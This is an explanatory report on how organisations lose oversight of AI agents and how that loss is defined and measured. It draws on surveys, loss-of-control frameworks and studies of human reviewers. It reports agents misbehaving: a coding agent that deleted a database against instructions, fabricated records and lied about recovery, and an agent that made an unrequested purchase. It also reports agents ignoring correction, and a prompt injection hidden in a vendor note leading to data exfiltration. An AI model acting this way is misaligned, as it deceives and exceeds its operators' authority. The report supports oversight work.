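# How organisations lose oversight of AI agents, and how that loss is measured

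## What organisations hand over to AI agents, and what oversight requires

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that uses software tools to carry out a task in several steps, with some freedom to choose the steps. The tools can be a company's email, order database, payment system or web servers. Adopters, the organisations that use agents in their own work, decide which tools an agent gets. Most are not the developers that build the models.

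People first used language models as chatbots, which took in text and returned text. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a review of research up to August 2026, describes the change since then as one in what a model's output can set off, such as a database query, an edit to a company's code, a task for another agent or the movement of a physical instrument. If a chatbot misreads an invoice, the person who reads its answer may still catch the mistake, but an agent that makes the same mistake may go on to pay the invoice.

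Agents also differ from older kinds of automation. A conventional invoice program follows rules that a programmer wrote in advance. It pays an invoice if the amounts match, sends it to a clerk if they don't, and stops when no rule applies. An agent is given a goal, and its model works out the steps as it goes, even in cases nobody wrote a rule for. This flexibility is most of an agent's commercial appeal, but it also means that nobody can list in advance everything the agent will do.

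The agent runs a loop in which the model infers a next step, the surrounding software carries it out with a tool, and the result goes back to the model, which infers another step. Zhu and Cai call this software the harness. It assembles the model's instructions, offers it a list of possible actions, handles passwords and keys, and may pause for a person's approval. They write the whole arrangement as S = (M, H, E, U), where M is the model, H the harness, E the environment in which actions take effect, and U the user or institution that delegates authority. The notation is useful because it separates ability from authority. A mediocre model with broad access to the accounts can do a great deal of financial harm that a brilliant model with no tools could not.

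### One invoice

A hypothetical manufacturer's finance department gives an agent a standing instruction to process incoming supplier invoices and pay the ones that are in order. An email arrives from a bearings supplier with an invoice for €8,400 and a note that the supplier has changed banks. The agent then does the following.

1. It reads the email and extracts the supplier's name, the order number, the amount and the bank account.
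2. It looks up the order and finds 200 bearings at €42 each, which comes to €8,400. The warehouse system shows that all 200 arrived.
3. It compares the bank account with the one in the supplier's record. They differ, and the line in the email offers an explanation.
4. It overwrites the account number in the supplier's record.
5. It releases the payment.
6. It files the invoice as matched and paid.

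The model took six actions in response to the department's one instruction. The instruction didn't mention changing the supplier's record, but the model did so because it had to deal with the new account before it could pay the invoice. If the supplier really has changed banks, a good clerk would have made the same change after phoning to check. If a fraudster wrote the email, the company has paid the fraudster, and the supplier's later invoices may be paid into the same account. In both cases, every tool worked correctly and the log contains no error.

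### Permissions and credentials

The agent's permissions determine what it can do at each of those steps. Permissions are the rules in each computer system about what an account may read, change or start. The invoice agent needs permission to read the mailbox and the order database, write to supplier records, and release payments, perhaps up to a set limit. An account proves its identity with a credential, such as a password, a key or a digital token.

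A permission is a firmer limit than an instruction. The finance department could write "never change bank details" into the agent's instructions, but the model might not follow them. If the agent has no write access to the bank-account field, any attempt to change the details fails. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, a Help Net Security article on a survey by the security company Illumio, draws the same contrast between guardrails inside the AI and an allow-list that software outside the agent enforces. An allow-list is a short list of the systems and data an agent may use and the actions it may take. Only a quarter of Illumio's respondents chose explicitly defining what an agent may do as one of their two main controls, the lowest share of any option.

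Suppliers sometimes change banks, and a company that wants its agent to update their bank details must add that action to the agent's allow-list. The allow-list then permits fraudulent changes as well as genuine ones.

Many adopters have not set up separate permissions for their agents. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026) reports a January 2026 survey in which the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit, asked 228 IT and security professionals how their agents identify themselves to other systems. Agents have their own dedicated identity at 36% of organisations, use a shared or generic account at 43%, and act under a person's identity at 31%. These figures overlap because one organisation may use several methods. Most respondents also agreed that agents often receive more access than their tasks need. Help Net Security's *40% of organizations struggle to retrace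 AI agents’ actions* (2026) summarises a report by the security company Palo Alto Networks, which found that 53% of software engineers log agent actions under their own identities or personal tokens. If the invoice agent runs under a clerk's login, the supplier record will show that the clerk changed the bank account.

### Three abilities

Oversight is the ability of responsible people to know what an agent is doing, judge whether it is right, and stop or correct it in time. This assumes that somebody is responsible, which may not be true. In the survey of 228 professionals, 15% were unsure who answers for an agent's unintended action, and most of the others named security, engineering or business departments.

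In the invoice case, knowing what the agent did means being able to find out that it changed the account number, when it did so, and which email it relied on. An entry that reads "invoice paid" is not enough.

A reviewer who can see a change may still be unable to judge it. Suppose a finance manager sees a supplier's old and new bank account numbers side by side. She can't tell from them whether the supplier has really changed banks or the request is a fraud, so she has to ring the supplier on a phone number she already had. If she lacks the time or the habit to do so, she is approving something she can't assess. Palo Alto Networks' report describes the same weakness in software work, where, according to Help Net Security, reviewers may approve a change before anyone has inspected the components and infrastructure that come with it.

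How quickly someone must intervene depends on how fast the process runs. Stopping it before step 5 costs the company nothing. After that, the company has to ask a bank to recover money that may already have moved on, and correcting the supplier's record won't bring it back. Few organisations seem to have measured how quickly they can intervene. ISACA (2026), an association of IT audit and governance professionals, polled more than 3,400 people in the field, and 56% did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system in a security incident.

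The abilities can fail separately. A company may keep a complete log that nobody reads, or a manager may spot a fraudulent payment immediately but have no way to hold it.

### Sheridan's supervisor

Engineers faced this problem decades before language models, in power plants, aircraft and ships where a computer had taken over the moment-to-moment control. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, worked out the standard account of what is left for the person to do. His term is supervisory control, by analogy with a boss who gives general directives to staff and gets summaries back. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, a workshop report for the US National Research Council, set out five functions:

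- **Planning** is deciding what the computer should control and when to shut it down. The finance department settles which suppliers and amounts the agent may handle.
- **Instructing** is putting the plan into the machine, which for an agent means its prompt, tools and permissions.
- **Monitoring** is watching normal operation and making small adjustments.
- **Intervening** is breaking into the automatic process to stop a task, start another or take over by hand.
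- **Learning** is drawing from experience what the next plan needs, for instance a rule that every new bank account waits for a phone call.

Monitoring and adjusting alternate at very short intervals, intervening and re-instructing at intermediate ones, and learning and planning at long ones. Sheridan's list of these functions varied. *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control* (Sheridan, 1984) adds a step between monitoring and intervening, for discovering when the machine has failed or finished. His short essay *Automation* makes that step the diagnosis of problems. The longer list fits the invoice better, because the manager can see a changed account number through monitoring but has to diagnose the problem to establish that the change is a fraud.

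Sheridan and Hennessy wrote that a person supervising a complex, semi-autonomous system cannot be aware of all events at once, and may be unable to weigh all the relevant factors even with all the information. They concluded that the system has to help by supplying exactly the information a decision needs in the most understandable form, alerting the supervisor to conditions that may need attention, and suggesting courses of action or their likely results. They also noted that operators' behaviour depends on how trustworthy the system seems, regardless of how reliable it is. An operator who distrusts it spends extra time checking, and past some point would rather do the job alone, and the agent then no longer saves the organisation money.

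Not all of this carries over to AI agents. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) points out that Sheridan had in mind physical systems with a clear ground truth. A gauge can show whether a reactor's temperature is within limits, but not whether an email is honest. Delegation to human staff is an imperfect model too. A new clerk learns from colleagues to ring the supplier before changing bank details, and a manager can ask whether the clerk understands why. An agent hasn't learned from colleagues in this way, so someone has to write the rule down. A capable model may have picked up general advice about invoice fraud in training, but the finance department can't count on it to apply that advice in a given case.

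### Where adopters put the person

Organisations can place a person at several points in this process. The strictest arrangement, called human-in-the-loop, requires approval before each action. For the invoice that means six approvals, five of them for steps a clerk could have done in the time it took to check them. A looser arrangement requires approval only for risky actions, so the agent reads, matches and files on its own but stops before it changes a bank account or pays more than a set sum. Under monitoring with power to stop, or human-on-the-loop, the agent proceeds unless someone watching halts it, which protects the organisation only if that person reacts in time. In review afterwards, a person checks a day's or a month's completed work. This can catch a pattern and prevent a repetition, but it happens too late to stop the €8,400 payment.

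Baum and colleagues argue that neither close control nor later review suits agents. Their example is an agent that manages a research leader's correspondence and handles dozens of items an hour. If she approves each message, she is doing the job herself again, but periodic reviews of patterns may show her the harm only once it is complete. They propose that she set rules, values and conditions under which the agent must consult her, then inspect the results and revise these limits. In Sheridan's terms, her work shifts from monitoring to planning and instructing before the run and learning after it.

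The argument is philosophical and no trial supports it. Its strength also depends on the task. An agent handling invoices can take only a few dangerous actions, and they are easy to name, so making it stop before changing bank details or sending large payments removes much of the difficulty. These stops don't prevent slow losses, though. If the agent accepts small overcharges on thousands of invoices, each falls below any sensible threshold, and only someone looking at the total will notice. Correspondence is harder to oversee than invoices because a damaging email may look much like a harmless one.

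The figures on how adopters choose between these arrangements are all self-reported by people in IT and security, who may not know how every team runs its agents. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) ran a second survey in January 2026, of 418 professionals, which the agent-security company Token Security paid for and helped to write. It found that 53% of organisations let agents act autonomously in low-risk tasks and have people review the riskier actions. Another 24% keep a person in the loop for most tasks, and 13% run their agents fully autonomously. The majority answer can include very different practices, since one company may class a change of bank details as high-risk and another may treat it as routine data entry.

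In the same survey, 38% of organisations said they require human approval when an agent exceeds its scope, 24% require a log entry, and 11% block the action automatically. In the bearings example, a log entry would record the payment without stopping it. Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), the full report on the survey, adds that monitoring is largely periodic (59%). If an agent pays invoices within minutes of receiving them, periodic monitoring amounts to reviewing payments already made.

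Illumio's survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, from October 2026, suggests that organisations are handing more decisions to AI. Help Net Security reports that 70% said AI in their organisation now decides and acts on its own in matters that a person had to approve a year earlier, and that roughly three in ten organisations would let an agent change a production environment (the live systems a business runs on) with nobody checking its work. The 70% figure counts an organisation the same whether it stopped requiring approval for calendar invitations or for payments.

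## What counts as losing control of an agent

Suppose a fraudster did write the email about the bearings invoice, and the agent has sent him €8,400. Whether the manufacturer has lost control of its agent depends on the definition, and published definitions differ widely. Some writers reserve the term for irreversible disasters. A 2025 US Senate bill defines it so loosely that breaking one company rule would qualify.

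### Severity and persistence

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, has tried to sort out these meanings. Its *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) reviews 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies. It identifies 40 scenarios that fit at least one of four leading definitions of loss of control, and estimates a cost for the 12 that were concrete enough.

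Stix and colleagues place each scenario on two axes, severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which includes keeping the system from taking further unintended actions and halting the process it has already started. They compare interruption to stopping a row of dominoes mid-fall, without standing the fallen ones up again. For the invoice agent, that means cutting off its access to payments and restoring the supplier's old account number before the next bill falls due. It doesn't include getting the €8,400 back.

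The two axes yield three degrees. A deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is easy to contain at little or no cost. A bounded loss of control causes great damage or suffering and is difficult, and perhaps very expensive, to contain. A strict loss of control causes total and permanent harm, such as human extinction.

The line between deviation and bounded loss of control comes from the US Department of Homeland Security. In a 2011 assessment it counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if the losses reached $1 billion, which Stix and colleagues adjust for inflation to about $1.4 billion. They convert a cost of D dollars into a score with the formula

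score = 100 × log₁₀(D) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

so that $1 scores 0 and $550 trillion scores 100. The $1.4 billion line falls at 62. The bearings payment scores about 27, and the manufacturer would have to lose the same sum more than 100,000 times to reach the line. On this scale the fraud is a deviation, and so is almost anything that could happen to a company of ordinary size, since few companies have $1.4 billion to lose.

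Stix and colleagues don't count deviations as loss of control. They classify two real cases as deviations. In one, a coding agent deleted a production database despite instructions to change nothing. In the other, OpenAI's Operator agent bought something when its user had only asked it to find the cheapest option.

The scale doesn't measure severity and persistence separately. The scenarios rarely described persistence in any detail, so Stix and colleagues used the same cost estimate for both axes. They defend this as roughly right for the 12 scenarios they plotted, but in an office, a problem can be minor and still hard to stop. For example, an agent might overpay each invoice by €50 when nobody knows how to switch it off. The harm is far too small for bounded loss of control, but a deviation is supposed to be easy to contain, so the agent fits none of the three degrees. A finance department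 is more likely to face this problem than a billion-dollar disaster.

### Control as a loop

Safety engineers start from how control works, whatever the size of the loss. Nancy Leveson's accident model STAMP, which engineers in safety-critical industries have used for decades, treats an organisation and its machines as a set of control loops. STPA is its method for finding hazards. *STAMP/STPA informed characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies both to systems that contain AI. A system is safe while it stays within stated limits, called safety constraints. The finance department's constraint might be that no money goes to an account nobody has confirmed. When the system leaves those limits, somebody has lost control of it.

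Each part of the control loop can fail. A controller issues a control action, which reaches the controlled process through an actuator, and a sensor carries information back to the controller. The controller chooses actions using a set of rules, called the control algorithm, and a process model, which is the controller's understanding of how the process behaves.

| Part of the loop | In the finance department | One way it fails |
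|---|---|---|
| Control algorithm | The manager's policy on when to hold a payment | The policy covers only payments above €10,000 |
| Process model | Her understanding of how the agent works | She thinks the agent checks new accounts with suppliers, as the clerk used to |
| Actuator | The hold function in the payment system | The hold takes an hour to work, and the payment leaves at once |
| Controlled process | The agent, with the mailbox, records and accounts it uses | The agent puts clearing the invoice ahead of checking who gets the money |
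| Sensor | Logs and alerts | The log omits the change of account |

STPA also sorts unsafe control actions into four kinds. The manager may fail to hold a payment she should have held, hold one that was in order so that the supplier stops delivering, place the hold after the money has left, or lift it before the supplier has called back. Barrett and colleagues expect errors in timing and duration to be especially hard to avoid with AI, because the agent can act much faster than the person.

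Some of the listed failures have nothing to do with technology. A manager may leave an agent running even though she knows she should switch it off, because her department can no longer process its invoices without it. A company may take a year without fraud as proof that its checks were unnecessary, and drop them.

An organisation can lose control of an agent even when every part of the loop works as its designers intended. This happened in the original invoice case, where no alarm sounded because nobody had asked for one.

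Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) base a definition on this view in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*. They analyse a coding agent inside an AI company, and say that the company has lost control when people can no longer "reliably constrain, audit, reverse, or halt" the changes AI makes in time to prevent serious harm. In the invoice example, the department can constrain the agent by locking the bank-account field, audit it by tracing who changed the number, reverse the change by restoring the old number, and halt the agent by revoking its credentials.

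Carlucci and colleagues reviewed public documents, mainly AI developers' safety frameworks, and found two gaps. The documents named someone with authority to widen an agent's deployment but nobody with authority to narrow it. They also described checks on each code change but not on the combined effect of many small changes. The developers may have people doing both missing jobs whom the documents don't mention. An organisation that adopts agents could easily have the same gaps. For example, a finance department may know who approves new permissions for its agent but not who removes them.

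STPA can show where control might fail, but not how often. Carlucci and colleagues say that different analysts would probably draw different loops and find different hazards. Barrett and colleagues consider only a single loop with a human controller, leave out interactions between agents, and demonstrate their framework on an invented case.

### Warning signs in the agent's behaviour

The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, borrows its approach from military intelligence. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, define loss of control as a hypothetical state in which a system has strayed so far from its authorised limits that the operator can no longer prevent, constrain or revert the results. They propose seven indicators that a system may be heading there:

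- scheming, or covertly pursuing other goals while appearing to comply
- manipulation of users, operators or other AI systems
- deception
- self-preserving behaviour, such as avoiding shutdown or hiding errors
- acquiring resources or access without authorisation
- goal misgeneralisation, the competent pursuit of a wrong aim that happened to give good results in training
- drift, a gradual worsening of the system's behaviour in use

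An indicator is a behaviour to watch for. When someone documents it in a laboratory or in live use, it becomes an indication. Indications inform a warning scale that runs from level 0 (none observed) to level 5 (control mechanisms have broken down and harm is occurring at scale).

Stix and colleagues class the database deletion as a deviation, but Tkeshelashvili and colleagues consider it a serious warning sign. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that the coding agent deleted the data, created more than 4,000 fake user records, and falsely told the operator that the database could not be restored. They see deception, self-preservation and scheming in this behaviour. The fake records and the false statement are evidence of deception, but whether the agent was also scheming or trying to preserve itself depends on why it produced them, which its outputs alone can't show.

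The warning scale doesn't settle how serious the case was either. Isolated incidents in live use are level 2. The criteria for level 4 are widespread incidents, three or more indicators in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm, but it is unclear whether all of them must be met. One deleted database could therefore rate a 2 or a 4. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues take no position on which level the world has reached.

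A department that watched for all seven signs could still miss an honest mistake that nobody was in a position to stop, such as the invoice agent's payment. The agent used permissions the department had given it, hid nothing, and resisted nobody. One could stretch goal misgeneralisation to cover the payment by supposing that the model had learned to clear invoices rather than to pay the right people, but a failure to doubt an email explains it just as well.

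The *International AI Safety Report*, an assessment by an international panel of experts, distinguishes active from passive loss of control, as Barrett and colleagues report. In active loss of control, the system works against the people in charge. In passive loss of control, people stop exercising meaningful oversight, for instance when a reviewer who has approved hundreds of correct payments no longer looks at them. Most of the seven indicators describe the active kind, while the invoice case is passive.

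### When the supplier has an agent too

So far the manufacturer has owned every part of the loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, examines what happens when one organisation doesn't own everything. It sorts deployments into three tiers by how much governance the interacting agents share. Under singular governance, one organisation controls all the agents. Under federated governance, several organisations run their own agents under common rules, as on a trading platform. In open environments, no common authority governs the agents.

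An adopter can change tier without noticing. Reid and colleagues warn that a system built to deal with human suppliers no longer falls under singular governance once a supplier uses an agent for its side of the exchange. Suppose the bearings supplier does this, and a fraudster has altered the account number in the supplier's billing records. The manufacturer's agent now correctly asks for confirmation, and the supplier's agent looks up the altered number and confirms it. The money goes to the fraudster even though both logs show a proper check.

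The manufacturer keeps some control because it can still stop its own payments, but it can't read the other agent's log, correct the other company's records or switch the other agent off. The two companies would have to combine their records just to work out what happened. Reid and colleagues add that in some failures the harm comes from many actions that were each reasonable. Better logs wouldn't identify a single step to blame in those cases.

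Agents that share an environment can also be hard to correct. Reid and colleagues describe an episode in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents built on several companies' models share a chat and a file system. One agent invented a list of 93 contacts, and another created an empty file with the list's name. Four agents then spent four days searching for the list, even though people kept telling them it didn't exist. The search stopped only when a human ended it. People could see the search and were able to stop it, but for four days they could not correct the agents.

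For most adopters, this problem is still in the near future. The companies that Reid and colleagues consulted in 2026 rarely connected agents to one another on purpose. The consultation covered a selection of firms in insurance, finance, online marketplaces and agent start-ups, so it can't establish how many suppliers already have an agent answering an ordinary email address.

### Events and conditions

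Reid and colleagues distinguish risk factors, which are conditions of a deployment that make failure more likely, from failure modes, which are specific ways of failing. An organisation can have a risk factor and never experience a failure. This distinction resolves much of the disagreement between the definitions.

An event is an out-of-scope action, meaning something an agent did that the organisation did not intend or authorise. A condition is a state of the organisation in which nobody responsible could have seen such an action, judged it and stopped it in time. It consists of one or more oversight gaps, which are missing abilities to see, trace, authorise or stop what agents do. Stix and colleagues' three degrees classify events. Carlucci and colleagues define a condition. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues do too, but their indicators are kinds of event.

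"In time" is the part of the condition that people most easily overlook. Stopping a payment takes three steps, and together they have to be quicker than the payment:

time to notice + time to judge + time to stop < time until the action is irreversible

Suppose an alert reaches the manager in 5 minutes, she needs 3 hours to get hold of the supplier, and cancelling takes 10 minutes. She is in control if the payment system holds transfers until the next morning, but not if it sends them instantly. One manager can thus control some of an agent's actions and not others, so a company can't give a single yes or no when asked whether it controls its agents.

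All four combinations can occur in the finance department, where the agent's instructions forbid it from paying a new account until someone has phoned the supplier, but no software enforces the rule.

The event can occur without the condition. For example, the fraudulent email arrives, and the agent breaks the rule, changes the account number and orders the payment. The payment system holds every first transfer to a new account overnight and alerts the manager, who calls the supplier, learns that it hasn't changed banks, cancels the transfer and restores the old number. The agent acted out of scope, but the department kept control of it. This is a near miss, a failure that somebody caught before it did harm.

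Without the hold and the alert, the agent's payments leave within seconds. It works under a clerk's login, and nobody in the department knows who could revoke its access. Over the year it pays 3,000 invoices correctly, because no supplier changes banks and no fraudster writes in. The loss of control exists as a condition all year, although no event occurs.

In the third version, a fraudster does write to that department. The agent pays him, then pays him twice more when further bearings invoices arrive. Two months later, the supplier rings to ask about three unpaid bills. The supplier record shows that the clerk changed the account number, but she remembers nothing about it.

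The last version has neither a loss-of-control event nor a loss-of-control condition. The hold and the alert are in place, and the manager has tested them with a dummy invoice. When the agent encounters a new account, it stops and asks her. She calls the supplier, which confirms that it has changed banks.

Suppose someone asks each department at the end of the year whether it has had an incident with an AI agent.

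| Version | Out-of-scope action? | Could anyone have stopped one in time? | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The manager cancels the transfer | Yes | Yes | Yes, if she counts near misses |
| 3,000 correct payments, no safeguards | No | No | No |
| The fraudster collects three payments | Yes | No | No until the supplier rings, then yes |
| The agent waits for the phone call | No | Yes | No |

The question misses the second department, which answers "no" just as the fourth does, though the fourth is safe and the second has only been lucky. The question also misses the third department for two months, because the gap that let the fraud through also keeps people from hearing about it. The first department, where oversight worked, is the most likely to know about its event promptly. A company that improves its alerts may therefore report more incidents even though its agent behaves no differently.

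An agent can break a rule without causing harm. If a supplier really has changed banks and the agent pays the new account without waiting for the required call, it has broken the rule, but the money has still gone to the right company. Some managers would call this an incident, while others would never learn that it happened.

Safety engineers worry most about the second department's position. Barrett and colleagues, following Leveson, describe how control decays while nothing goes wrong, until some trigger exposes several weaknesses at once. Organisations usually make the mistake of fixing only the trigger. If the third department just blocked the fraudster's email address, it would be equally exposed to the next fraudster. Barrett and colleagues recommend auditing the controls regularly, and reviewing them whenever the system changes, to find weaknesses before an event exposes them. The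 finance department could send its own agent a false change of bank details and time how long anyone takes to stop the payment.

Apollo Research's web summary of *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix and colleagues, 2025) describes the same position on a much larger scale as a "state of vulnerability". In this state, a highly advanced system has enough access and ability that one malfunction could cause a bounded or strict loss of control. Until that happens, the loss of control is "suspended".

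### Is "loss of control" the right name?

Many researchers and officials want to reserve the term for outcomes that are very hard or impossible to reverse. The *International AI Safety Report* describes systems outside anyone's control with "no clear path to regaining control". That excludes the invoice agent, because the department can revoke its password. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". If an agent breaks a written rule about bank accounts, its owners arguably can't reliably direct it. The US bill, from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, goes further and includes any system that deviates from its operators' rules or works beyond the scope they intended.

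Stix and colleagues accept that the European code, read literally, includes everyday failures, but they argue against that reading because the code treats loss of control as a systemic risk, one with a significant impact on the EU market, and a deleted database has no such impact. They add that all 12 of their costed scenarios far exceed the $1.4 billion threshold, the lowest at about $30 billion. This second argument is weaker than it looks, because they mainly chose works about the implications of future AI progress, which were unlikely to discuss small failures such as misdirected invoices.

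Their practical worry is more persuasive. If people call every permission error a loss of control, officials may start treating the term as a false alarm, and the public may dismiss the serious risk along with the trivial one. Apollo Research warns of overreaction to minor failures and too little preparation for serious crises. The remedies also differ. Removing write access to one field fixes the invoice agent but would do little against a system that could obtain access for itself.

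The graded scale usually offered to separate minor cases from extinction works only if each case is reported with its grade, such as "deviation". A headline that some percentage of companies have "lost control" of their agents omits the grade, so the reader can't tell whether the companies had a cancelled transfer or something far worse. "Out-of-scope action" and "oversight gap" are less dramatic terms, but they describe what happened or what is missing without implying a catastrophe.

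One factual question in the dispute is whether small failures give warning of large ones. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues assume that they do, and even Stix and colleagues allow that some deviations may be early warnings. The STPA view gives a reason to agree, since a company that can't stop a wrong payment may be equally unable to stop something worse if it connects the same agent to more important systems. But when a false email fools an agent, we learn little about whether a more capable agent would resist correction. Past records can't settle the question because, as Carlucci and colleagues note, there has been no catastrophic loss of control to trace back to earlier signs.

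## What studies of people supervising agents show

Real reviewers are less dependable than the finance manager in the versions of the invoice story that ended well, where she judged correctly as soon as an alert reached her. A reviewer can have the authority and time to stop an agent and still approve a wrong payment because they checked the wrong thing or had stopped checking.

### Does supervising agents make people worse at it?

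Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising agents weakens the abilities people need to supervise them.

Someone who uses an agent has to approve its actions and foresee what they might lead to, while also trying to get her own task done. The agent produces plans, tool calls and explanations faster than she can read them, so she starts approving by habit. She loses situation awareness, the human-factors term for noticing what is going on and understanding what it means. She also gets less practice at the underlying work, because she no longer does it herself. Both make it harder for her to recognise a serious error when one occurs.

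Bainbridge made the core of this argument in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), writing about industrial plants and flight decks. Automation had left people there with two tasks, watching the machine and taking over when it failed, and she thought both were harder than they looked.

Taking over control of a process requires skill, which fades without use. Bainbridge cites studies in which experienced operators moved a process smoothly to a new level with few actions, while beginners made it swing back and forth around the target. An expert who has only watched for a long time may perform like a beginner, and has to take over just when something unusual is happening. He also lacks a feel for the current state of the plant, which operators who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get.

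Watching an automated system is no easier, since experiments on vigilance had found that even highly motivated people can't keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making operators write a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And if a company installed the computer because it decides better than the operator, the operator can't check its decisions in real time, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task". The last irony she described was that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the most spending on operator training.

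Bainbridge took the half-hour limit and the difference between experienced and inexperienced operators from studies, and reasoned from them about what would happen in automated plants. Mitchell and colleagues extend her reasoning to AI agents. The analogy holds only in part. A manager who approves invoices has no fine manual skill to lose, but may well forget which suppliers tend to overcharge. Bainbridge's operator also had too little to look at, whereas a person approving an agent's actions may get a prompt every few minutes, nearly always for a harmless action.

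Mitchell and colleagues draw on research into older automation, studies of chatbots, and early evidence of weaker brain connectivity in people who write essays with a language model, but they present no new data. Much of their evidence about agents consists of developers' own accounts, including an interview study that Passi co-wrote. A developer's report of feeling distant from their code doesn't establish that their ability has declined. None of the studies described below tested this directly, which would mean following two groups for several months, one supervising agents and the other doing the same work by hand, and then giving both the same flawed output to review.

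Mitchell and colleagues also speculate about a potential feedback loop. If developers train models on users' approvals, a tired user's hasty approval counts as a success, and training may favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would make the next user's review even shallower. Nobody has yet shown this happening in a deployed agent.

They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to assess, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as it works. This difference is a good reason to expect slower adaptation, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt.

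### Six reviewer-hours in every hour

Even a reviewer whose skills never fade has limited time. Suppose a company runs 20 agents, each of which asks for approval 12 times an hour, and a careful review takes 90 seconds:

20 agents × 12 requests × 90 seconds = 21,600 seconds = 6 hours

The company needs six people reviewing without a break the whole time the agents run. If it has only one reviewer, she has 15 seconds per request.

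These inputs are invented, but an experiment offers a check on the 90 seconds. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and asked each to approve or deny 12 requests from an agent, half of them unsafe. In the leading example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, and it then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, but the problem lies in how the agent made the file several steps earlier.

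Each volunteer used one of four approval screens. The last column below applies their median times to the 240 hourly requests in the example.

| What the reviewer saw | Median time per decision | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests refused | Reviewer-hours for 240 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 16.3 s | 55.0% | 8.3% | 1.1 |
| The exact details of the action | 23.4 s | 43.3% | 10.0% | 1.6 |
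| Those details, the user's original restriction and a full log | 38.6 s | 32.5% | 12.5% | 2.6 |
| The same facts, arranged to show the action's overall effect | 33.2 s | 24.2% | 14.2% | 2.2 |

These volunteers usually took less than 90 seconds, so the company might manage with three reviewers. But volunteers who saw a full log typically took 39 seconds and still approved about a third of the unsafe requests. The lone reviewer, with 15 seconds per request, would have to work slightly faster than the group whose screen showed the least information, and that group approved more than half of the unsafe requests.

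Most of the improvement came from giving people the relevant facts. The new layout may have helped further. Hossain and colleagues estimate that it did 7.9 percentage points better than the log, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests on each screen.

Better screens also had a drawback, as people with the full log refused one legitimate request in eight. If nearly all of the company's 240 hourly requests were legitimate, that would mean about 30 wrong refusals an hour, and someone would soon tell the reviewer to be less strict. Half the requests the volunteers saw were unsafe, which probably made them more suspicious than an office reviewer would be.

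If only risky actions need approval, and one request in ten reaches a person, the six hours become 36 minutes. Oversight then depends on the rule that picks out risky actions, and a rule that checks only tools and recipients would let the auditor's file through. Hossain and colleagues also tested software that traces where each file came from and blocks suspect actions without asking anyone. It cut the number of runs in which one agent carried out an unsafe action from 52 to 6 out of 120. But the software needs a complete record of the agent's activity. When some of that record was missing, it caught only 51 of 80 violations that built up over several steps.

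### The shortcuts developers take

Software developers have supervised agents for longer than people in most professions. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. All used agents for work at least weekly, 12 daily, and 13 had programmed for seven years or more. The interviewer let them say what oversight meant to them and asked what they did before, during and after an agent's run. Two of the researchers then grouped the answers into themes.

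The researchers found that developers did four kinds of work when supervising agents. Before a task, developers set limits, such as a list of things the agent must never delete. They then planned with the agent, breaking a large job into pieces small enough to test. The third kind, watching the agent while it worked, was rare. They talked most about the last kind, reviewing the result afterwards.

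In Sheridan's terms, these developers planned and instructed a lot but monitored very little. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that this is because the tasks were small, and an agent that finishes quickly leaves little to watch. People supervising agents on longer jobs may behave differently.

Some reviewed thoroughly. One developer, working on software that other teams depended on, said: "I read every single line. I approve every single line." But reviewing an agent's code is slow, because the reviewer didn't write it and there is so much of it. Each correction also means another full review, since the agent may have changed something else along the way. The interviews revealed four shortcuts:

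- Developers read the agent's plan and assume that it did what the plan said.
- If the code passes its tests, they take it to be correct.
- They skim the output, or the agent's summary of its changes, for anything odd.
- In an unfamiliar area, they trust the agent because they can't judge its work. One had shipped a feature in a programming language he or she hadn't known a month earlier.

Another developer gave the same prompt to two different agents and felt more confident when their answers agreed. This check is useful only to the extent that the agents don't tend to make the same mistakes.

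Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, and the arithmetic above supports this view. But interviews can't show how often a shortcut lets an error through. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, so one company's habits weigh heavily in the results. The researchers expect less experienced people in poorer organisations to struggle more, which is plausible, but the study didn't test it.

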